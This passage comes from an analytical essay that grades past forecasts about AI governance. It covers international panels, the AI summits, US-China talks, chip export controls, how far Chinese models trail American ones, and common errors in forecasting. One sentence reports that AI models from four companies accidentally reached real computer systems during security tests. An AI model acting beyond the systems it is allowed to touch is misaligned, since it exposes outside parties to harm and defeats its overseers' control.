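Of the bodies Ho and colleagues described, only the first exists in anything like that form, and there are two versions of it. Bengio's International AI Safety Report came out in an interim version in May 2024 and in full in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, with the United States voting against. The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, a rule Ho and colleagues had recommended borrowing from the climate panel.

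They had also warned that a commission with broad political membership might struggle to reach consensus, and that looser advisory panels might suit such a fast-moving subject better. They were right about speed. Bengio's group published its first findings six months after the Bletchley summit, while the UN took more than two years after the summit just to choose its experts.

The researchers described a range of ways to check compliance. In the least intrusive, countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In the middle of the range, an outside body checks that national regulators do their jobs. In the most intrusive, inspectors visit large data centres. The researchers expected each step to be harder to agree on, because states fear that rivals will cheat and that inspectors will learn their secrets. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention got verification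 only after a struggle, and negotiators for biological weapons often failed to get it at all. The record so far fits this expectation, since no two rival states have accepted even the middle step for AI.

The researchers' best reason for hope was that training an advanced model takes so much computing power that inspectors could track it. That reason has since weakened. They cited estimates that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold every two years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* later estimated a sixfold improvement every year, which implies a 36-fold fall over two years. After two years, inspectors would have to watch data centres between three and four times smaller than the researchers had reason to expect.

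The closest thing to an international inspection took place without a treaty in July 2026, when the British and American testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They published their findings four days before its developer, Moonshot, planned to release the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model; inspectors with treaty rights could have insisted on running the rest.

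### Four summits

At Bletchley the governments wrote that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They met in Seoul that May, then in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, so Bletchley did start a regular process, as hoped. But the summits gradually moved away from their original focus on dangerous models. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, while France held an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit, both of which covered much more.

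China took part in the first summit, at Bletchley Park in autumn 2023, despite doubts that it would. British politicians had argued over whether to invite it, and the government could not promise that it would come, but China sent a vice-minister and joined the declaration. It was more cautious in Seoul and did not join the ministers' statement, though the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the companies' safety pledge. The companies that signed promised to publish their safety policies by the Paris summit, and several missed that deadline.

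About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the final statement of the Paris summit, but the United States and Britain, which had set up the first AI safety institutes, declined. Doubters had expected other countries to hold out. The British government said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech to warn against too much regulation. A year later in New Delhi, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration, which was voluntary.

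The State of AI Report predicted in 2023 that the next twelve months would bring "limited progress on global AI governance beyond high-level voluntary commitments", as reported in *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year* (Perrigo, 2023). A year later, the State of AI Report marked the prediction a hit because the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul were still voluntary and high-level.

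That reasoning omits a binding convention on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened for signature on 5 September 2024, inside the forecast's twelve months. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it that day. It obliges countries to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security, lets each country choose how to apply it to private companies, provides for no inspectors, and takes effect only after five countries ratify it. "Limited progress" is still a fair description, so the forecast held, but a forecast of "no binding treaty text" would have been wrong.

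Perrigo's article also includes a forecast, missing from the State of AI Report's scorecard, that problems with enforcement and interpretation would stop the EU's AI Act from being widely adopted as a model. Perrigo wrote the night before the report came out, so the forecast may have been cut from a draft. It would probably have counted as a hit, since few governments have copied the Act.

### Washington and Beijing

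The United States and China have gone slightly further with each other than the summits did. After President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts, which match on the main points: the two countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

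The two texts differ in small ways. The American version schedules the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese version "in" November. The American version calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council's English text calls it an "AI Dialogue". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The different names are a reason to be careful with any claim about the agreement that rests on one side's word.

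An incident channel is far weaker than the inspectorate OpenAI had in mind, but it has some value. During the summer of 2026, models from four American companies accidentally reached real computer systems in security tests. If such a model got into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing would need a quick way to find out that it was not an attack. So far there is only an agreement to build the channel, and neither text gives a date for opening it.

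The public knows about the leaders' next talks, in Shenzhen in November, mostly from officials' descriptions. Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese account was that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

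The promise Bessent described would go well beyond one that already exists in writing. In November 2024, the White House and the Chinese government each published accounts of a meeting in Lima at which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country wanted to hand that decision to a machine. A promise about military decisions in general would also cover choosing targets, which armies already do with the help of AI. A forecast of a written US-China commitment on AI by 2026 would have been right for nuclear weapons but wrong for military uses as a whole.

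### Denying China the chips

Ho and colleagues listed the international efforts that existed in July 2023, and their only entry for controlling AI inputs was the restrictions on chips. The United States had announced its rules in October 2022, and by the following summer Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chip-making machines, had restricted sales too. The most forceful coordination on AI so far has therefore been among allies restricting sales to China, which was also signing declarations with them.

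Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote the best-known early analysis, *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, within days of the American announcement. He described four restrictions that made sense only together: China could not buy the best AI chips, use American software to design its own and have them made abroad, buy the machines to make advanced chips at home, or buy American parts to build such machines. He called this policy "strangling with an intent to kill".

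Allen's main forecast was that the gap in performance "will grow over time". The American rule covered chips above fixed speeds for both calculation and communication with other chips. If officials never moved the limits, the world's best chips would keep improving while those China could buy would not. The forecast was about hardware, and Allen gave no date or number of years. Many people have since remembered it as a different prediction, that Chinese AI would stay years behind.

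Allen also warned that American rules did not apply to Chinese-owned companies operating in other countries, that the Commerce Department was slow to blacklist Chinese firms, and that Congress was not giving the department enough money for enforcement. Most of the recent increase in its export bureau's budget was for unrelated work, such as regulating exports of small firearms. In TIME's *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China*, he argued that the controls were "fundamentally unilateral" and needed allies to join. Japan and the Netherlands soon did, so that condition was at least partly met.

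Critics whom Allen quoted and answered made the opposite forecast. They argued that Chinese chip designers lacked the customers they needed to match the American company Nvidia, and could not attract those customers until they matched it. By keeping Nvidia out, Washington would hand those customers to Chinese firms, which would hurt Chinese data centres for a while but leave China's chip industry stronger. Allen accepted this logic for a ban on chips alone but thought that the other three restrictions would prevent that outcome.

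Allen was mostly right about chip factories. Allen (2025) testified in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, had been stuck for years at the 7-nanometre generation, while the world's leading factories had moved on to newer generations of 3 nanometres and below. But Allen had also written in 2022 that Washington was trying to put SMIC's older 14-nanometre line out of business, and the line stayed in business.

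The forecast of a growing gap assumed that the limits would stay fixed, but the Biden and Trump administrations both changed them. Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the 2022 limit on communication speed, such as the H800, and sold them to China legally until the Biden administration tightened the rule in October 2023. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip.

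The critics were right that Chinese data centres would suffer. Their longer-term forecast has no deadline, so it cannot be scored yet, though Chinese chips had not replaced Nvidia's after four years. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent was delaying its next model and that Alibaba expected slower cloud growth until 2028, which an analyst at Counterpoint Research attributed to the restrictions.

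### How far behind Chinese models are

The best evidence on the claim people usually have in mind, that Chinese AI would stay years behind, comes from Epoch AI. Its researchers measured China's lag on the Capabilities Index for each day since 2023, counting scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. All the models at the frontier in that period were American.

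The lag of Chinese models was longest in spring 2024, because none beat GPT-4 until that May, 14 months after OpenAI released it. When the data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 from April, so the lag was about eight months. A forecast that Chinese models would be "years behind" was therefore wrong at every point in the record, and so was a forecast that China would draw level by the end of 2025.

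Assessments of the gap between the top American and Chinese models differ widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that it had "closed almost completely". In April 2026, the US government's testing body, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests that DeepSeek chose to publish made the model look about two months behind.

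Part of the explanation is that some tests have become too easy to separate the models. On one set of mathematics contest problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private programming test the scores were 44% and 78%, and on abstract reasoning puzzles they were 46% and 79%. CAISI combined its tests into one scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, so its odds were about twelve times better. CAISI's job includes supporting American competitiveness, but it chose its tests before seeing any results, and its figure is close to Epoch AI's average.

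Kimi K3 caused a similar disagreement in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5, then five weeks old, in tests of building web pages, and that it cost less than competing American models. The State of AI Report counted that result as a hit for its 2025 forecast that a Chinese laboratory would top a major ranking, but noted that Kimi K3 led in only one kind of task.

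Six days after the Axios article, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published hacking results that they called preliminary. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In tests on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control, while the best models did so about 20 times. The institutes did not convert these results into a lead in months. On this evidence, America still led in hacking, the skill that worried governments most, even if it no longer led in web design.

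### What the lag would have been without the controls

Nobody knows how far behind China would have been without the US export controls. Epoch AI's index starts in January 2023, three months after the controls began, so it has no earlier period for comparison. DW (2026) puts China's earlier lag at up to five years. If that is right, the lag shrank greatly while the controls were in force, but it might have shrunk faster without them.

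Allen thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without the export controls China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei began selling a 7-nanometre AI chip, made by TSMC in Taiwan, before Nvidia had one. Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. According to CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, other Chinese designers were perhaps only a year behind Nvidia before the 2022 rules. Allen also quotes Chinese executives, including DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

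Allen disputes the common objection that export controls only push China to become self-sufficient. He points out that China came to dominate solar panels and electric cars, where America restricted nothing and in some cases helped. He admits that fear of controls did change behaviour. In 2019, when no significant controls applied to it, the memory-chip company YMTC assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from its factories. He thinks this shows that controls made China want independence more, but not that they helped China achieve it sooner.

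Liang also gave a number. He said that restricted chips forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. Suppose a Chinese laboratory equals an American one in every other way. It can match a given American model once better algorithms have cut the computing needed by the same factor, and the time this takes depends on how fast algorithms improve:

| Extra computing needed | Lag if efficiency triples each year | Lag if efficiency rises sixfold each year |
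|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 5 months |
| 4 times | 15 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 15 months |
| 100 times | 50 months | 31 months |

With the sixfold estimate, Liang's handicap is worth five to nine months, close to the lag that Epoch AI measured. The match could easily be a coincidence, since Chinese laboratories also have fewer chips in total, which should lengthen the lag, and train on the answers of American models, which should shorten it. Still, the table suggests why both sides of the argument have evidence. If algorithms improve this quickly, controls can hurt a laboratory badly and still leave its models only months behind. At that rate, keeping a rival three years behind would take a handicap of more than 200 times.

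### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers also got around the controls. CSIS cited a precedent from 2015, when Washington banned sales of Intel's best processors to a Chinese military university. The university bought them through shell companies and went on building leading supercomputers. Allen imagined in 2022 that Chinese cloud companies might order 10% more AI chips than they needed for dozens of data centres abroad and smuggle the surplus home. Axios reported in 2026 that Chinese companies had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through "extensive smuggling networks". No reliable public count of smuggled chips exists, so nobody can work out what the controls would have done if officials had enforced them fully.

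Renting chips was simpler and, until recently, legal. A Chinese laboratory could pay for time on Nvidia chips in another country, train a model there and bring home only the weights. The US government acted against this on 19 November 2026, just over four years after Allen warned that the rules did not reach Chinese companies abroad. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips destined for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

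Forecasters are already predicting the rule's effect. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the rule and American companies' efforts to prevent model copying as parts of a wider attack on the methods Chinese laboratories have relied on. The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its rented chips. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) forecasts a lag of up to nine months. That would be a setback for Moonshot, but only two months more than the average lag between 2023 and 2025, and much less than the 14 months of early 2024.

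## Errors that the predictions share

Five mistakes seem to recur across forecasts about chips, Chinese models, elections, biology and law. With so many claims, anyone can find two examples of almost any mistake, so this section also gives the strongest case against each of the five.

### Taking a test score for an effect

Some forecasters used a model's test results to predict how much people would gain or suffer from using it. After AI outscored virologists on an exam, forecasters expected it to more than double beginners' success in the laboratory, but it made no measurable difference there. Estimates of how many tasks AI could speed up led people to expect mass unemployment by 2026, which did not happen.

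Forecasts of company ratings are prone to the same mistake. OpenAI grades the dangers of its own models, and the AI Digest survey that opened in late 2024 asked whether those grades would rise during 2025. The median forecast was 60% for hacking rising from low to medium, 65% for autonomous action doing the same, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons rising from medium to high. All three grades rose, so the forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

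Epoch AI took the weapons result to mean that forecasters had underestimated how much models help non-experts. That may be true of GPT-5.2, which came out after the laboratory trial. But OpenAI's rating is a judgement about what a model could do and doesn't show how many beginners would succeed with it.

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* takes a more careful approach. GovAI, a British research centre, found few published accounts of how hacking ability would lead to harm, so it wrote one for worms, programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It identified the main obstacle as finding "elite exploits", which need no action from the user, give an attacker extensive control and work on widely used software. A high score on easier hacking tasks is weak evidence that a model can find such exploits.

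Revenue is the best evidence that real-world effects don't always trail test scores. The respondents who forecast the tests fairly well expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Ajeya Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish about test scores and much too bearish about revenue, the reverse of the conventional wisdom. *AI 2027* came much closer. According to the AI Futures Project, it predicted an $18 billion revenue run rate for OpenAI, and the actual figure reached about $20 billion.

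Revenue may be an exception because customers pay before they know whether a product helps, so a subscription counts immediately even if the buyer's profits never rise. The mistake therefore seems to affect forecasts much more when the outcome requires many people to change how they work, vote or commit crimes than when a single buyer can decide it.

### Right direction, wrong date

Some predictions were right about what would happen but badly wrong about when. AI-made attack ads became normal in American campaigns two years later than people expected, and the EU softened its AI Act later than the State of AI Report predicted. Other events came earlier than expected. AI matched a top team of virologists by April 2025, though most of the people surveyed had expected this after 2030.

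Forecasters were still making the second kind of mistake at the end of 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey, closed on 20 December, that asked for the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the hard part had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. Each extra problem adds almost seven points, so luck may have contributed.

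Technical results generally came sooner than people forecast and political ones later, with exceptions in both directions. Models did worse than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, and the American government forced two models off the market before most people expected it to restrict any.

Forecasters can get dates right over short periods. The AI Digest respondents predicted the FrontierMath score a year ahead with an error of less than a point. They had a recent score to start from and a trend to extend, which people who forecast elections, laws or attacks seldom have.

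Traders who bet on wars have the same trouble with dates. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) studies Polymarket, where a contract pays a dollar if an event happens by a stated date, so its price is roughly the probability traders give the event. The United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026. A week earlier, the contract for a strike by that day cost 20 cents and the one for a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike that year was likely, but gave it only about a 27% chance of coming by 28 February if it came at all.

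Across hundreds of such sets of contracts, only about an eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. One day before the first public report, prices pointed the right way for 56% of the geopolitical events that happened. They did so for all 51 interest-rate decisions, whose dates traders knew in advance. If people with money at stake know so little about timing, the missed dates in AI policy probably have more to do with forecasting in general than with AI.

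### Taking the present for permanent

Many predictions depended on governments staying as worried about AI's dangers as they were in the autumn of 2023. That assumption made licensing of the strongest models look likely, but Congress has not required it. It also made Britain and the United States look like natural leaders of the AI summits, but both refused to sign the Paris statement 15 months after Bletchley.

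But the worry came back. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that two leading models had been held back from general release within a month, and described a broader shift in Washington's approach. People who wrote off the 2023 mood in 2025 made the same mistake as those who had expected it to last, which was to assume that the current mood would continue. Some forecasters avoided this mistake. In October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit, the State of AI Report correctly predicted that global governance would make limited progress.

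Forecasters also assumed that AI development would continue along the same lines. Lawmakers who set fixed thresholds for training compute assumed that developers would keep improving models mainly through larger training runs. Some officials and executives assumed that Meta would keep supplying the best open models. Both assumptions proved wrong within about two years.

Always betting on change would not have worked either. In 2024 the State of AI Report correctly forecast that challengers would make no meaningful dent in Nvidia's position. It was also right that an open model would overtake OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests, as DeepSeek's R1 did. It was wrong to forecast that Apple's research would build momentum for AI that runs on personal devices.

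Forecasters made the same error about politics and technology. They assumed that recent conditions would last and based their other predictions on that assumption.

### Counting an announcement as its implementation

A government or company can sign, pass or publish a measure long before it takes effect. The EU's duties for high-risk systems were legally due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them days before. At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish safety policies by the Paris summit, but several missed that deadline.

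The American rule on AI diffusion is a purer case. The Trump administration dropped it four months after the Biden administration published it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement. A forecaster who counted the rule at publication would have recorded a control on model weights that the government never enforced.

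The government carried out its June 2026 order against Anthropic within hours, before Congress had passed any law on the subject and against the government's own published guidance. Mayer Brown notes that three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote access to software as outside export law, and that they were still on the Commerce Department's website. Anyone who forecast from these documents would have expected no enforcement. Announcements are therefore a poor guide because governments can go beyond them, though they fall short far more often.

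### Leaving out the response

People often forecast a harm, or the effect of a policy, as if nobody would react to it. Forecasts of election chaos did not account for how voters respond to false stories, since the ones they accept mostly suit them already. The forecast that American export controls would steadily widen the gap in chips did not account for Nvidia designing new products just under the limit, or for Chinese firms renting chips abroad.

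Defenders react as well. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that AI can greatly improve defences, so it could even reduce cybercrime overall. *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether such an attack would occur before 2025. The 132 forecasters gave a final probability of 0.4%, and it did not occur. They seem to have allowed for something like this defensive response, though they may also have thought that the models of the time were too weak to matter.

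This explanation fits sexual abuse images least well. Although charities and police were already fighting them, the number of AI-made videos that the Internet Watch Foundation found rose 260-fold in a year. The British forecast, which made no allowance for a response, was right. Offenders can make the images on their own computers, where companies and filters can't stop them. A response matters most when defenders control something the attacker needs, such as an audience, a bank transfer or an unpatched program.

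### Bias or noise

A bias pushes forecasts in the same direction each time, so people can correct for it in advance. Noise has no consistent direction, so trying to correct for it only adds error. There are too few predictions from 2022 to 2024 to separate the two by counting how many came true. If a forecaster gives events a 70% chance and they happen only 60% of the time, a scorer needs about 180 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of noticing. The 2022 to 2024 editions of the State of AI Report contain 29 forecasts, and most authors made only a handful.

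The outcomes also depend on one another. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the actual results on three written tests. Better training methods raised all three scores together. If the results were independent, those probabilities would put the chance of all three at about 1 in 740, which would be strong evidence of poor forecasting. If a single cause decided all three, the chance could be as high as 7.2%, or about 1 in 14, and the misses might be bad luck. Trump's election in November 2024 likewise decided several claims about American policy at once.

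Experts have a poor record of predicting politics in general. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He went on to collect forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. The errors in AI policy predictions may therefore be typical of expert political forecasting.

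Larger collections of forecasts do show biases, which differ by subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, in which events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though with systematic errors in some important fields. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Research from Tel Aviv University*, reports that the forecasts were too high for military conflicts, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that the prices of political contracts sit too close to 50%.

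The technology forecasts erred in the opposite direction from the forecasts for AI tests in 2022, which were far too low. One possible reason is that many technology questions are about whether a company or an agency will do something by a date, so they resemble the political claims, which tended to come true late or not at all. A general rule that people underestimate technology, or that they overestimate it, is too broad to be a useful correction.

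Graders are biased too, because they know what happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were also told how the war ended rated that ending as more likely than people who weren't. Further experiments showed that people were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had affected their judgment. Anyone who reads a 2023 forecast today also knows what happened next, and will find some mistakes more obvious than they were at the time.

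The best protection against hindsight is to check whether anyone pointed out the mistake before the result was known. In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues distinguished spreading a message from changing minds. Hooker warned in 2024 that the link between compute and risk was changing fast. Both points were made before the evidence came in, so they don't depend on hindsight. Nobody seems to have warned in 2023 that export law could reach a chatbot, so it would be unfair to count missing that as an error.

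Grading predictions before all their deadlines have passed can also make accurate probabilities look too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of 100,000 events, and the forecaster's probabilities still seemed too low when graded early. This happens because an event with a 2030 deadline can be counted in 2026 only if it has already happened. Otherwise, the prediction is still open and is left out.

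A few such cases can affect a large record. Lehmann took 2,018 resolved events from Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the share of events that happened, relative to the forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points.

Several of the most striking underestimates of AI can be scored already only because the event came early. These are the virology exam, the programming score for 2030, the cyber centre's "unlikely to 2027" and the Mathematical Olympiad, a question the tournament's organisers could treat as resolved only because a machine had reached gold standard. That leaves the three written tests in the 2022 tournament and the hacking test in the AI Digest survey, which all had fixed dates and forecasts that were too low. Forecasters did underestimate AI, but there is less evidence for this than there appears to be.

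The error about dates has the best support because it also appears in markets unrelated to AI. The error about announcements is also fairly well supported, since official records show when a duty took effect. The error about responses is the easiest to invent in hindsight, because a grader who knows that a harm did not happen can nearly always find a defence to credit for preventing it.

### A restriction that did not count

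The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

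Two days after the survey closed, the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of customers because the administration had asked it to. These are the terms of the question, applied to both events:

| Term | Order on Fable 5 | Request about GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three governments acts | Yes | Yes |
| On safety grounds | Yes, if national security counts | Yes, if national security counts |
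| Restricts | Yes, by legal order | Disputed |
| The initial public release | No, it came three days later | Yes |

The institute decided that the order did not count, because the model was already public. If the letter had arrived on 8 June instead of 12 June, it would probably have resolved the question four years before the panel's median date. The institute said it would watch whether events around GPT-5.6 met the terms.

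GPT-5.6 is a harder case. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman discussed the model with the Commerce Secretary the day before the plan became public, and that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic switched off its models. At the government's request, OpenAI limited early access to organisations the government had approved. When the limits ended in July, a White House official denied having given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company needed no permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If the official was right, there was no legal restriction to lift, but the limits still kept some customers from using the model until then.

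The panel's figures imply a chance of about 11% a year until the end of 2028, or about half a percent for any 16 days. In the 16 days after the survey closed, one event met all but one of the question's terms, and another met all of them on a generous reading. This suggests that 50% by 2030 was too low for the kind of event the panel was asked about, since the American government is plainly willing to hold models back. The EU has had power to act against general-purpose models since August 2026, which some of the panel saw as the earliest plausible trigger.

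A formal government order before a release could still take years. Forecasters who expected a late date argued that voluntary restraint by companies replaces government action. Events in June 2026 gave this argument some support, because a government that gets what it wants by asking has little need to issue an order. A forecast that counts only formal orders can reasonably stay near 50%, but if requests that companies obey also count, the event has already happened.

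### Cybercrime losses and a major disaster

The panel made two forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, one for slow AI progress and one for rapid progress. They are easier to judge against two simple baselines that extend the rise in losses between 2022 and 2025. One adds about $3.6 billion to losses each year, and the other increases them by about 27% each year.

| Year | Same dollars added | Same growth rate | Panel, slow AI | Panel, rapid AI |
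|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25bn | $27bn | $25bn | $31bn |
| 2028 | $32bn | $43bn | $35bn | $50bn |
| 2031 | $42bn | $87bn | $46bn | $70bn |

The panel's forecast for slow progress is close to the first baseline. Its forecast for rapid progress is above both baselines until 2028 but well below constant growth by 2031. A reader who had only the panel's figures would therefore take a loss of $80 billion in 2031 as proof of an AI crime wave, although compared with the second baseline it would look like slightly slower growth than before.

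Reported losses can't show how much AI contributed. GovAI concludes that even estimates made afterwards will be uncertain and need several kinds of evidence. At most one of the panel's two forecasts can be scored, because one assumes slow AI progress and the other assumes rapid progress. The panel's most interesting claim, that rapid progress would make losses in 2031 about 52% higher, compares the two forecasts, so nobody will be able to score it directly.

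The third forecast concerns an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Assuming that such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

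Metaculus forecasters were much more worried than the panel. In early 2025, they gave 80% to *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which required at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The panel's damage threshold was a hundred times higher, which could explain much of the gap. But Metaculus forecasters also gave 40% to an AI malfunction before 2032 with at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. Almost any such event would also meet the panel's terms, so it should be less likely than the panel's event, yet its probability was more than twice as high.

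The two crowds therefore disagree about more than wording, and their track records aren't enough to determine who is right. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views about risks up to 2100.

Grading the disaster forecast may be difficult even after a disaster. The panel most often expected AI to introduce errors into critical infrastructure or help with cyber attacks. If most power companies use AI by 2035, investigators will find that AI was in use during almost any large failure, and will have to decide whether it caused the failure. A forecast about AI can therefore come true because AI has spread, even if it poses no new kind of danger.

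### Corrections, and the evidence for them

The easiest correction is to state exactly what is being measured. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that one of the panel's published figures seemed to be the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, when the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25% while believing the chance was zero.

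Clear wording would have prevented that confusion and the doubt over GPT-5.6, because it ensures that forecasters answer the same question and that graders score their answers to that question. No study cited here shows that it also makes forecasts more accurate.

There is better evidence for asking about several deadlines at once. Fan and colleagues found that warnings of an event within seven days, based on Polymarket prices, were more often right when they used every deadline instead of a single contract. Forecasts spread over many dates are also easier to grade fairly, and Lehmann recommends them because a scorer can check them at any time, without waiting for the last deadline. The panel's 25%, 50% and 75% dates for a restriction are a simple version of such a forecast.

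Fan and colleagues also recommend publishing recall, the share of actual events that forecasts had rated at least 50% likely. Polymarket has advertised 90.4% accuracy a month ahead, but a trader who always answered "no" would be right in 74% of its yes-or-no markets. Similarly, in AI policy, a forecaster who answered "no new restriction" every month since 2023 would have high accuracy but would have missed the restriction in June 2026.

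Indirect evidence supports adding a baseline, since many individuals in the 2022 tournament would have scored better by copying "no change" or "the trend continues". Both rules would have failed on the AI tests of 2022, where progress jumped, so a baseline works best as a starting point that forecasters have to give reasons for leaving. The group's median forecast also scored about one standard deviation better than its typical member, a large gain and a good reason to combine several people's forecasts.

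Forecasting a law and its enforcement separately requires three probabilities. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Congress passes a law on frontier models by the end of 2028, a 40% chance that officials use it against a company by 2030 if it passes, and a 15% chance that they act under older powers if it doesn't. The chance of enforcement is then 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.15, or about 33%. Two people who put the chance of "regulation" at 70% and 33% may therefore agree about everything, if one means passing the law and the other means enforcement. The 15% reflects the Anthropic order, and few people would have included it before June 2026.

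Nobody seems to have tested whether splitting a question in this way improves forecasts about laws. The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with trees of conditional questions, including one on AI, from May 2022 to October 2023. The method is sensible in theory, but each extra branch adds an estimate that could be wrong, and people often reason carelessly about conditional questions.

AI forecasters could make this cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised ones. A ministry once had to pay thousands of dollars and wait weeks for a team of superforecasters, but it can now get a rival forecast almost at once. However, Alexander's first open question is whether AI can handle conditional forecasts,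 which are necessary for predicting a law and its enforcement.
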